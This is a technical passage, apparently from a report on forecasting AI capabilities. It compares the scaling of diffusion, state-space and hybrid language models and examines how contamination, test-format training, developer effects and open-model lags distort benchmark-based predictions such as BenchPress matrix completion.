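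They showed their exponents only in plots. von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, read them as 0.0615 for masked diffusion and 0.0633 for ordinary models. If those readings are right, the gap would grow from 16 to about 22 over a further 100,000-fold increase in compute, but such a small difference between the exponents could easily come from errors in reading the plots.

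Von Rütte and colleagues also objected that the earlier experiments used one learning rate and one batch size (the amount of text per training step) throughout, and that the fitted law assumed the loss could fall to zero. They tuned both settings in 510 runs, with models of 25 million to 570 million parameters and five mixtures of masking and random replacement. The exponent was 0.0496 for pure masking and 0.0522 for pure replacement.

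To check these laws, they trained two 3-billion-parameter models, one masked and one uniform, at 10²¹ operations, and a 10-billion-parameter uniform model at 10²² operations. The losses were close to the predictions, even though the largest run used about 50 times more compute than any run used to fit the laws. This is good evidence that losses can be forecast within the diffusion class. The test doesn't give a compute multiple, because the researchers trained no ordinary models for comparison. They compared their 10-billion-parameter model with a published trend for DeepSeek's ordinary models, but they note that the losses aren't directly comparable.

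Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*, used the same compute range, training text and tokenizer as Nie and colleagues, and also trained ordinary models. They reproduced the finding that masked diffusion needs 16 times as much compute as ordinary models, and a training loss with less random variation reduced this to 14 times. Uniform diffusion needed 23 times as much. Eso-LM, a variant that restricts attention so that it can reuse earlier computations and generate text faster, needed 32 times as much. They describe the exponents as comparable to those of ordinary models, but they too give them only in plots.

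The most thorough comparison is an October 2026 study by Wang and colleagues, which covered about 1,700 models over the same range of budgets. They also counted attention operations, which the formula 6 × N × D leaves out. In the smallest diffusion models, calculating attention scores took about 29% of training compute, compared with 17% in ordinary models of the same size.

Using the old bound on the loss, Wang and colleagues found a multiple of 17.8, close to the published 16. Scoring the same models exactly lowered it to 12.8, so nearly a third of the gap came from how researchers had measured it. The later reductions came from changes to the models. Block diffusion with 32 tokens per block had a multiple of 9.6. Splitting the network into one part that reads the finished text and another that fills in the current block lowered this to 7.8. With the same split, blocks of eight tokens gave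 4.6 and blocks of four gave 3.0.

| Study | Compute range (operations) | Exponents | Compute multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ | masked 0.0615, ordinary 0.0633 (read from plots) | 16 |
| von Rütte and colleagues | fit up to about 2 × 10²⁰, checks at 10²¹ and 10²² | masked 0.0496, uniform 0.0522 | none |
| Sahoo and colleagues | 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ | comparable, in plots only | masked 14 to 16, uniform 23, Eso-LM 32 |
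| Wang and colleagues | 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰, check at 3 × 10²⁰ | ordinary 0.0618, masked 0.0659, block 0.0624 to 0.0657 | masked 12.8, block 3.0 to 9.6 |

Smaller blocks make a diffusion model more like an ordinary one, since a model with one-token blocks would write from left to right. With smaller blocks, the model also loses some of the speed that makes diffusion attractive. The multiple of 3.0 therefore applies to a design between full diffusion and ordinary models, and it doesn't show that the original estimate for full diffusion was five times too high.

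If an analyst knows only from a release page that a model uses diffusion, the multiple could be anywhere from 3 to 32. She can narrow this range a lot if the page also gives the block size. Wang and colleagues list the block sizes that developers have used in large models, including 32 for the 100-billion-parameter LLaDA2.0 and 4 for SDAR.

### Whether the gap changes with scale

Within each study's measured range, the gap between diffusion and ordinary models is close to constant, as borrowing requires. The multiple for Wang and colleagues' divided model with 16-token blocks stayed between 5.9 and 6.7 at all five budgets. They then trained it and an ordinary model at 3 × 10²⁰ operations, three times the largest budget in the fit. The fitted laws predicted a difference in loss of 0.257, and the measured difference was 0.262.

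Beyond that range, whether the gap shrinks depends on how one fits the curve. Wang and colleagues' main laws have no floor, and their diffusion exponents are slightly higher than the ordinary one, so the gap should shrink. But every model they tested at 3 × 10²⁰ had a loss about 1.1% above its prediction, which suggests that the curves are starting to flatten. Adding a shared floor of 1.5 improved the predictions and reversed the order of the exponents, with 0.147 for the ordinary model and 0.131 for diffusion with 16-token blocks.

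The reversal happens because the ordinary model is closer to the floor, so an equal drop in both losses covers a larger share of its remaining distance to the floor. Starting from a multiple of 6.3 at 10²⁰ operations, the law without a floor gives a multiple of about 5 at 10²⁵, and the law with a floor gives about 22. Neither number is a reliable forecast, since 10²⁵ is 100,000 times the largest budget in the fit. The five budgets also don't provide enough evidence to choose between the laws, because floors anywhere from 1.2 to 1.8 fit them almost equally well.

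Combining exponents from different studies is riskier still. Two teams using different text, tokenizers and training settings measured exponents of 0.0615 and 0.0496 for masked diffusion. The gap between those exponents is several times larger than the gap between masked diffusion and ordinary models in either study that measured both. If the analyst took 0.0633 for ordinary models from one study and 0.0496 for diffusion from the other, she would conclude that diffusion falls a further 6.5% behind in loss with every hundredfold increase in compute, which is far more than any team that trained both classes itself has found.

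The evidence is better that two kinds of diffusion model improve at different rates as compute increases. In von Rütte and colleagues' runs, uniform diffusion had a 3.2% higher loss than masked diffusion at 10¹⁸ operations, but only a 1.7% higher loss at 10²¹. Their exponents imply that the losses would be equal at nearly 10²⁴ operations. Small runs could therefore rank the two designs wrongly for larger runs, as they did with Tay and colleagues' Evolved Transformer.

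### When training text is scarce

All the multiples above assume enough fresh text to train a model on each token about once. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 diffusion models and 100 ordinary ones on datasets of 25, 50 or 100 million tokens, with up to 800 passes through the data. With 100 million tokens, ordinary models reached their best loss, 3.71, after 50 passes, then got worse as they overfitted. Diffusion models were still improving at 500 passes, when their loss was 3.55.

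The researchers summarised this with a formula for how much fresh text the repeated text is worth:

D′ = U + U × R × (1 − e^(−(E − 1)/R)).

U is the number of different tokens, E is the number of passes, and R determines how quickly repetition loses its value. After R repeats, another pass is worth about 37% as much as fresh text. The fitted R was 513 for diffusion and 32 for ordinary models. (A table in the same paper gives 494 and 31.)

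If a model makes 100 passes over 100 million tokens, it reads 10 billion tokens in total. By the formula, this is worth 9.1 billion fresh tokens for a diffusion model and 3.2 billion for an ordinary model. However long training lasts, the ordinary model can get at most about 33 times the value of a single pass, and the diffusion model about 514 times. The constant for ordinary models is less certain, since the formula explained 76% of the variation in their losses, compared with 98% for diffusion. An earlier study estimated the constant for ordinary models at about 15.

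Diffusion models do worse than autoregressive ones when text is plentiful, but better when text is scarce and compute is plentiful. Prabhudesai and colleagues estimate that diffusion overtakes at about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations with 100 million tokens, and that ten times more text raises this threshold about 150-fold. For the 15 trillion tokens in the earlier compute example, their formula puts the threshold near 10³¹ operations, about ten million times what that model used. Extrapolating that far is very unreliable, but the estimate gives no reason to expect a crossover for a typical large language model. The result matters more for fields where data is scarce, such as robotics, though Prabhudesai and colleagues tested it only on text.

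It is also unclear whether the advantage comes from the model class or the training recipe. Prabhudesai and colleagues think diffusion models benefit from training on many orderings of the same text. They found that neither hiding tokens nor randomly dropping attention links during training helped ordinary models, but training an ordinary model on 16 orderings of each text brought its performance close to a diffusion model's.

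*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) disputes this explanation and attributes most of the benefit to the random removal of tokens. In its experiments, ordinary models matched or beat diffusion models when trained with dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network) and weight decay (a penalty on large parameters). *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports that such noise helps ordinary models but does not bring them level with diffusion models. Tuning may explain the disagreement. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes that earlier comparisons tried only one or two kinds of noise on ordinary models and did not vary the settings systematically. The 32 may therefore reflect the usual training settings for ordinary models rather than a limit of the class.

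### A different mix of abilities

Wang and colleagues conclude that classes with lower loss also do better on benchmarks, because at equal compute the classes ranked in roughly the same order on both. Their results also allow a stricter comparison between models with nearly equal losses. The masked diffusion model trained with 10²⁰ operations had a loss of 2.78, slightly worse than the 2.74 of the ordinary model trained with 10¹⁹. If the two classes had the same mix of abilities, these two models should have similar benchmark scores.

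| Benchmark | Ordinary, 10¹⁹ operations (loss 2.74) | Masked diffusion, 10²⁰ operations (loss 2.78) | Ordinary, 10²⁰ operations (loss 2.39) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 60.8% | 61.0% | 67.7% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 37.7% | 39.2% | 42.9% |
| HellaSwag | 30.2% | 33.4% | 40.1% |
| SciQ (science questions) | 60.6% | 68.5% | 72.4% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 19.0% | 29.6% | 30.8% |

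On PIQA, the diffusion model scored about the same as the ordinary model with equal loss. On LAMBADA, it scored 10.6 points higher than that model and nearly matched an ordinary model with the same compute and a far lower loss. Interpolating between the ordinary models' scores gives a compute multiple for each benchmark, which is how many times as much compute the diffusion model used as an ordinary model would need for the same score. The multiple is about 1.2 on LAMBADA, 1.5 on SciQ, 4 on HellaSwag, 5 on ARC-Easy and more than 10 on PIQA. It is roughly 3 when calculated from the average score on the eight benchmarks the researchers kept, and 12.8 when calculated from the loss.

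These per-benchmark figures are rough, because each score has a standard error of up to 2 points and Wang and colleagues trained each model only once. The diffusion model was also larger than the ordinary one, which may have helped it on some tasks regardless of class. But Prabhudesai and colleagues saw a similar pattern in models trained on little data. With 500 million different tokens, their diffusion model beat the ordinary one by 11 points on SciQ and 7 on LAMBADA, and the two were level on PIQA.

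Sahoo and colleagues found the same pattern in larger models. They trained an ordinary model and three diffusion models, each with 1.7 billion parameters, on 2.1 trillion tokens. The masked diffusion model scored 16 points below the ordinary one on PIQA and 22 points below on ARC-Easy, but only 1.5 points below on RACE, a reading comprehension test. One guess is that diffusion models are relatively good at using a given passage, because they learn to use context from both directions, and relatively poor at recalling facts about the world. None of these teams designed an experiment to test this guess.

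The same models seem to do better in mathematics than their losses suggest, though the evidence is weaker. After further training on school maths problems, the uniform diffusion model solved 65.8% of GSM8K, compared with 62.9% for the ordinary model, even though its loss was worse. With 1,319 questions, a lead of 2.9 points could be due to chance. The masked model scored 58.8% in the paper's main table but 61.7% under another of the listed training settings, so masked diffusion may nearly match the ordinary model.

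A clearer case is the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" fails to answer questions that start from B. Nie and colleagues report that their 1.1-billion-parameter diffusion model overcame this problem, while the ordinary models GPT-3 and Llama 2 13B did not, though both were much larger and had far more training. Adjusting the offset of an ordinary scaling law could not have predicted this result.

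An analyst with a diffusion model therefore has another reason to vary her seed benchmarks, which should include at least one test that supplies a passage and one that relies on stored knowledge.

### State-space and hybrid models

State-space models also have an unusual mix of abilities, and here the reason is better understood. In simplified form, the model updates its fixed-size summary h after each token x with

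h_t = a_t h_{t−1} + b_t x_t,

where a_t controls how much of the old summary it keeps and b_t how much of the new token it adds. In Mamba, both depend on the current token, so the model can learn to keep a name and forget a filler word. A transformer instead stores a record of every earlier token and can look any of them up, so its memory grows with the text.

This puts a hard limit on how much text the model can copy. A random token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries about 15 bits of information. If the summary holds a million bits, it can't exactly store more than about 67,000 random tokens, and a trained model will store far fewer. Ordinary prose is easier because it is predictable and rarely has to be repeated word for word.

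Such a weakness can have little effect on the average loss. Suppose that 1 token in 100 requires exact recall from far back in the text, and that a transformer gives the right token a probability of 0.9 while a state-space model gives it 0.2. The state-space model's loss is 1.5 higher on those tokens but only 0.015 higher on average. If the average loss is about 2.5, the gap is 0.6%. With an exponent of 0.05, that corresponds to a compute multiple of 1.13, so an analyst who saw only the loss would treat the two models as equals.

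*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) reports this kind of mismatch. It proves that a two-layer transformer can copy strings whose length grows exponentially with the model's size, while a model with a fixed-size state can't. It also compares Mamba with Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same dataset. Mamba had slightly better perplexity at a given size, but Pythia was much better at copying text and at looking up a number in a phone book placed in the prompt.

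The difference persists at larger scale. In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024), Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues trained transformers and state-space models with 8 billion parameters on the same data. The pure state-space models matched or beat the transformer on many tasks but did worse on the phone-book test and on MMLU with five worked examples in the prompt. This is consistent with Mayilvahanan and colleagues' finding that a switch to state-space models barely changed the relationship between text loss and test loss, because a relationship that holds for common question-answering tests can fail to reveal a weakness in long-range copying.

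Hybrid models keep a few attention layers and use state-space or similar layers for the rest. Waleffe and colleagues' hybrid beat their transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by 2.65 points on average, even though only about 7% of its layers used attention. Unlike the pure state-space models, it could retrieve exact tokens from earlier in the text.

*A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) compared 72 models with 340 million or 1.3 billion parameters. Each combined layers that have a fixed-size memory with some amount of full attention. The proportion of full attention hardly affected language-modelling performance, but raising it significantly improved recall. The paper recommends one full-attention layer for every three to six fixed-size-memory layers. So even within this one class, a design choice that barely affects the loss can determine whether a model finds a fact in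 its prompt.

Developers have since built larger hybrids. NVIDIA reported in 2025 that its Nemotron-H models, which replace most attention layers with Mamba layers, were at least as accurate as similarly sized transformers such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. This gives some support to treating hybrids as ordinary models with a different offset, but it is weak evidence about architecture alone because the models also differ in their training data. Some developers now combine diffusion with hybrid architectures. Wang and colleagues list FLARE, a 2026 system that applies diffusion to hybrid models with up to 9 billion parameters. Their own multiples come from plain transformers, so an analyst who applied them to FLARE would be extrapolating to a model that differs in both architecture and use of diffusion.

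## Whether equal scores mean equal ability across developers

Even two ordinary transformers can get the same score for different reasons. One may be good at the subject, while the other may have been trained on some of the questions, trained more on that kind of test, or tested with better tools. Methods that predict capabilities from a model's scores usually treat 60% from an unknown company's model the same as 60% from one of Google's.

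The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index shows where this assumption comes in. With one extra term, it becomes

logit(score) = α_b (C_m − D_b) + u_{d,b},

where u_{d,b} is any advantage that developer d's models have on benchmark b beyond what their capability explains. The index sets u to zero. If u is positive only on the analyst's seed benchmarks, it inflates her other forecasts, as unusual strength at coding did in the earlier example. If u is 0.5 on every benchmark and the slopes are equal, her forecasts of other benchmark scores will be right. She will still overestimate how well the model does at work that no benchmark resembles.

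### Test questions in the training data

Contamination raises u only on the affected benchmarks. Suppose a model can solve half of a test's questions unaided and has memorised the answers to a random fifth of all the questions. It scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. A model that can solve 90% unaided would gain only two points from the same leak, so contamination inflates weaker models' scores more. If the analyst extrapolates from the first model's score on this test alone, her forecast for an equally hard clean test is ten points too high. If the test is one of five equally weighted seeds and the other four are clean, the error falls to about two points.

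Developers can remove copied questions from their training data, but some get through. *BAITBENCH* (2026) cites earlier work in which paraphrased questions escaped filters that look for matching text. In other cases, models had learned from datasets that were built from a benchmark but contained no exact copy of it.

*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) reports a more thorough check, comparing 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks to look for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. The analyst can't repeat this for her model because she doesn't have its training data.

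### Prompts, tools and reasoning budgets

Test conditions can also differ by developer. According to Zeng and Papailiopoulos, randomness in how a model generates text can move a score by 1 to 3 points between runs, and changing the testing software can move it by more than 5. They also warn that developers' own figures may be optimistic. BenchPress keeps one configuration per model, usually the one the developer features, so it may list one model's score at its highest reasoning setting beside another's at an ordinary setting.

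Anthropic claimed 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Epoch AI ran the test 16 times and got an average of 55%, give or take 3 points. It attributes the gap to different settings. The gap is about 0.42 logits. If scores rise by one logit per tenfold increase in compute, as in some of the earlier examples, that equals the gain from training with 2.6 times the compute.

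The analyst can avoid most of this by running her five seed benchmarks herself with the settings used for the comparison models, but she can't correct every published score in the table she predicts from.

### Training aimed at the type of test

A developer can prepare a model for a kind of test without showing it the test itself. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this training on the test task and don't consider it cheating. Some developers mix question-and-answer data into the main training text, and others rewrite ordinary text to look more like questions. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mix of training data partly based on which mix gave better benchmark results.

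To find out how much this matters, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They split them into those trained before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report such practices. For each benchmark they fitted

A = α max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r.

A is accuracy, C is training compute, r is the guessing level, and c_e is the point on the log-compute scale where scores start to rise. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute.

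They then trained every model on the same material, in three passes, and tested it again. The material was about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other benchmarks for the multiple-choice tests, and about 600,000 problems for maths.

| Benchmark | Difference between newer and older models | After equal preparation |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |
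| ARC-Challenge, as multiple choice | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

The older models gained far more from the preparation, and none of the remaining differences was statistically significant. The researchers also produced the lead artificially by giving some of the older models one round of preparation. Those models scored 8.6 points higher than their unprepared versions on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. After both groups received further preparation, the difference fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

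The results for ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag help to separate practice from contamination. Evaluators normally score these two benchmarks by checking which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question, without listing the options. In that format, newer models had no significant lead. Their lead appeared when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the options and asked for a letter, as MMLU does. On MMLU, the lead shrank from about 7 points to 0.8 when they stopped listing the options. If newer models had simply memorised the questions, some of the lead should have remained after the format changed. They seem mostly to have been better at answering multiple-choice questions.

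The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. Its questions have no answer options to remove, and training on 600,000 maths problems may teach a model mathematics as well as the style of the test. The older models may therefore have caught up by getting better at maths, rather than by showing an ability they already had.

The family offsets that a law such as Sloth estimates can partly reflect familiarity with the test rather than efficiency, and that part will not carry over to a benchmark of another type. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5, which probably had very different amounts of practice. At first, Qwen 1.5 looked best on both MMLU and GSM8K, and every Pythia model was at the guessing level. After equal preparation, all three families followed similar trends.

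Equal preparation also makes small models more useful for forecasting. Before this preparation, the older models' MMLU scores began to rise at about 1.3 × 10²² operations. After 64,000 practice questions, they began to rise at 5.6 × 10²⁰, and a straight line against log compute explained 95% of the variation in scores, up from 63%. A small model that scores at chance might therefore give a usable seed score after some practice.

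The analyst could do this with her downloadable model. If it has 8 billion parameters, three passes over the 30 million tokens of multiple-choice practice take 6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 9 × 10⁷, or about 4.3 × 10¹⁸ operations. That is less than a hundred-thousandth of the training compute in the earlier 8-billion-parameter example. But she would have to prepare the comparison models too, and she often can't do that with a closed one. The score after this preparation is also the better guide to what somebody could get out of the model with a little fine-tuning, but an ordinary user gets the unprepared model.

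The main experiment used base models, the newest of which are now about two years old. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found much the same in 36 instruction-tuned and chat models. Nearly every large developer probably trains for multiple-choice tests now, so developers may differ mainly in how much they train for newer formats, such as agent tasks. An obscure developer may have trained its models less for those formats, or may have trained them for little else.

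### A pattern that follows the developer

After accounting for general ability, some of the remaining variation in leading models' benchmark scores is related to which company developed them. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) applied principal component analysis to the scores behind the Capabilities Index. It included benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, using the highest score when a model was tested at several reasoning settings. It converted the scores to logits, then filled in each missing score with a weighted average from the five most similar models.

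The first component accounted for about half the variance, and its weights that were largest in magnitude were positive, as one would expect of general ability. Epoch AI shows the size of the second component only in a chart, and calls it borderline significant because it was barely larger than random data of the same shape would produce. This second component has high positive weights on computer-use and office tasks, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35). It has negative weights on video understanding (−0.35) and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level maths problems (−0.26).

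The component is called "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all from Anthropic, while the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5 and three versions of GPT-4o. The analysis filled in missing scores using similar models, which often come from the same developer, so this may have strengthened the pattern. BenchPress also needs a second factor, but that doesn't show that the two factors are the same.

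Epoch AI suggests two possible reasons why one component explains so much. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. The second component is weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic worked hard on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced maths as a result.

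If one deep ability drives scores across subjects, an obscure company's coding score is strong evidence of its model's ability in chemistry. If the correlations depend on companies that can afford to train for everything, a company with money for only one or two specialities may not show them at all. Scores from the large developers that fill the score matrix can't show which is true, because they would look nearly the same either way. Epoch AI suggests testing models on an unusual task they can't have been trained for, but outsiders don't know what a model was trained for.

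### How far open-weight and Chinese models trail

People often sum up a whole group of developers with a single lag, which is how many months earlier the best closed models reached the same level. The group is usually developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, or Chinese developers, and the leading members of the two groups now largely overlap. Published estimates of the lag differ by a factor of about four, even for a single model, so it is risky for an analyst to apply one of them to her model's chemistry ability.

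For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest index value and looked for the latest date when the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. When the open model's best estimate had to be higher than the closed model's, the average was six months. The average gap in the index was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart, so the first rule makes the lag look short.

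*How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, measured how long after a closed model first passed a given score, such as 40%, an open model did the same. The lag was 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions are not available for training. Contamination and test-directed training would explain the difference, but there are other possible explanations. All three reasoning benchmarks were private, so the difference might reflect the type of task. Evaluators who want to keep questions secret also often run open models through outside hosting companies, where faulty set-ups can lower scores. Finally, OpenAI had access to FrontierMath material, which could have helped closed models.

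The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on benchmarks it had chosen in advance and found that the model performed similarly to GPT-5, which was released about eight months earlier. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro appeared to match models released only about two months before it.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, using 70 narrow tasks and a set of simulated networks, which it calls ranges. One range is a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months before it, while on the ranges it matched one released nearly seven months before it. AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because there are fewer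 ranges than narrow tasks.

| Model | Tasks | Lag in months | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | benchmarks DeepSeek chose | about 2 | CAISI, from DeepSeek's data |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | narrow cyber tasks | 5 | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | five fields, some tests private | about 8 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | narrow cyber tasks | 4 | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | cyber ranges | just under 7 | AISI |

Differences between rows for the same model must come from the tasks, the settings or the way of calculating the lag. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a personal page by yaroslavvb (2026), gives another estimate for GLM-5.2 of 3.4 months, based on a general index from the company Artificial Analysis. Differences between the models show up only when both take the same test. On the narrow cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were a month apart. On the 32-step range, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude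 Opus 4.5, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model that was already seven months old.

AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results, and CAISI's scores support this warning. In the overall rating, shown in the last row below, a model rated 200 points higher has three times the odds of solving a task.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
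|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| PortBench (software, private) | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% | 73% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | 46% | none |
| FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (maths) | 100% | 92% | 97% | 90% |
| Overall rating | 1260 | 999 | 800 | 749 |

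DeepSeek V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points on hacking, PortBench and the puzzles, but matches or beats it on science and maths. GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model with a similar overall rating, has nearly the same profile, close to Opus 4.6 on science and maths but far behind on PortBench. So the narrow gap on science and maths is largely a property of the exams, several of which are too easy to separate these models, and is weak evidence that the Chinese developer trained for these well-known exams.

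PortBench is a particularly useful check because CAISI has never published it. GPT-5.4 mini, a US model that matched DeepSeek on the public tests, scored three points lower than DeepSeek on PortBench. If the public tests greatly overstated DeepSeek's ability, GPT-5.4 mini should have scored clearly higher. This evidence comes from one private test and one pair of models, and DeepSeek's small lead in maths could still reflect extra training for competitions. DeepSeek's hacking score can't show whether equal scores mean equal ability, because CAISI estimated it from a subset of the tasks with a formula that assumes no developer has a special advantage.

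The choice of comparison model can also make a model look like an exam specialist. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in November 2025, the model beat Claude Opus 4 on OTIS-AIME, by 84% to 67%, but trailed it on SWE-bench Verified, by 56% to 67%. Much of this contrast came from Opus 4, which was strong at software and weak at competition maths. OpenAI's downloadable model, gpt-oss, also beat Opus 4 on OTIS-AIME (73%) and did much worse on SWE-bench Verified (43%). Against GPT-5, Kimi was slightly ahead on another maths contest (93% to 92%) and far behind on Cybench (40% to 73%).

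An analyst comparing her model with the best in chemistry should therefore not use a general lag. DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged by about eight months overall, but it trailed GPT-5.5 by only five points on FrontierScience, which covers physics, chemistry and biology, and by 39 points in hacking. A lag is also a poor measure of the distance to today's best model when the frontier has just advanced sharply. AISI notes that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large advances that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at 6 to 7 months, with a newer Z.ai model, GLM-5.3, in the lead.

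### Testing whether items behave alike

Exam designers check whether a question favors one group by testing for differential item functioning. A question shows this if people of equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly depending on their group. For AI models, the group can be the developer. A difference in overall scores isn't enough to show that a question favors one developer's models, because those models may just be better.

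CAISI's rating applies a simpler version of the index formula to single tasks:

p = σ(θ_i − δ_j),

where p is the chance that model i, with ability θ_i, solves task j. The task's difficulty, δ_j, is the same for every developer. To test this, a researcher adds a term for the developer:

logit(p) = θ_i − δ_j + g_j x_i,

where x_i is 1 for the developer's models and 0 for all others. If g_j is zero, the task treats everyone alike. Suppose that other developers' models of a certain ability solve a task half the time, and this developer's equally able models solve it 73% of the time. Then g_j is about 1, and the developer's models have 2.7 times the odds.

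The researcher estimates each model's ability from anchor tasks that she has reason to think are fair, excluding the task being tested. She then fits g_j and checks whether it is larger than chance would explain. Adding a term, x_i multiplied by θ_i, can show whether the advantage grows or shrinks as models get better. Tasks also differ in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones. If the formula omits this difference, as CAISI's does, a task that separates models sharply can appear to favour a developer only because that developer's models are stronger.

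Choosing the anchors is the difficult part, because if a developer's models have the same unfair advantage on every task, the formula will treat it as ability and every g_j will be zero. Private or newly written tasks make the best anchors, since nobody can have trained on them. The same problem arises when a model has been tested on only one benchmark. CAISI estimated the cyber capability of Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model, from a single benchmark with 41 tasks, and reported a wider margin of error for it. That margin can cover chance variation from using only 41 tasks, but not the possibility that the benchmark suits some developers' models better than others.

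An analyst also can't tell the cause of a large g_j from its size alone, but rewriting the questions helps to find it. If the advantage disappears on fresh questions of the same type, the model had probably memorised the old ones. If it remains on fresh questions but disappears in another format, as the newer models' lead on MMLU did, practice at the format is the more likely explanation. An advantage that remains after both changes is probably a real strength in the subject and should appear on other tests of it.

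Researchers need many models to test whether equal scores mean equal ability across developers. Models from the same family tend to be similar, so five Claude models are closer to one observation than to five. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues accounted for this by grouping models by family when they calculated statistical significance.

The analyst has only one model from her company, and it gets each question either right or wrong, so she can't test the formula's predictions on single questions. She can test them on groups of questions. If the formula predicts 50% on 100 chemistry questions, chance alone gives a typical error of up to 5 points, so only a gap of about 10 points or more would stand out. If she checks 20 such groups, she should expect about one to show a gap that large by chance.

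## How many measurements of a new model are enough, and where errors concentrate

The analyst has time for about five benchmarks, so she must predict the rest of her model's scores or leave them blank. For a well-known language model, five scores typically predict the others to within about five or six points. The error is probably larger for an obscure model, though nobody has measured by how much.

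### How BenchPress fills in the table

Matrix completion estimates the empty cells of a table from the filled ones. Film services use it to guess how a viewer would rate a film from the ratings of people with similar taste. BenchPress does the same with models in place of viewers and benchmarks in place of films.

The software first converts percentage scores to logits, then rescales each benchmark's known scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In this rescaled form, the prediction for model m on benchmark b is

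x̂_mb = x̄ + (x̄_m − x̄) + (x̄_b − x̄) + u_m · v_b.

Here x̄ is the average of all known scores, x̄_m is the model's own average and x̄_b is the benchmark's. The last term corrects for models that do better on some kinds of test than on others. Each model has two numbers, u_m, and each benchmark has two, v_b. The software multiplies them in pairs and adds the results to get this term. Finally, it reverses the rescaling and the logit to get a percentage.

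The rescaling sets every benchmark's average to zero, so x̄ and x̄_b are both zero and the formula simplifies to x̄_m + u_m · v_b. The software adds the benchmark's difficulty back when it reverses the rescaling.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos find u and v by minimising the squared errors on the known scores plus a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of the squared values in u and v. The penalty keeps the correction small where there is little evidence for it. The software solves for u with v fixed, then for v with u fixed, and repeats. It averages the results from ten random starting points.

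Suppose the analyst's model scores 73% on a coding benchmark, which is a logit of about 1. The benchmark's average logit is 0 and its standard deviation is 1, so her model is one standard deviation above average. With only this seed score, x̄_m is 1, which explains the score completely, so the penalty sets the correction to zero. BenchPress therefore predicts that the model is one standard deviation above average on every benchmark. On a chemistry benchmark with an average logit of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8, that gives a logit of 0.3, or 57%.

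She then runs a maths benchmark, and the model scores exactly average. The model's own average falls to 0.5, and the chemistry prediction falls to about 48%. The model did better at code than at maths, and the correction can now use that difference. If the correction for chemistry is −0.2, the prediction becomes 44%. As with the Epoch Capabilities Index, one unusual seed score distorts every other prediction.

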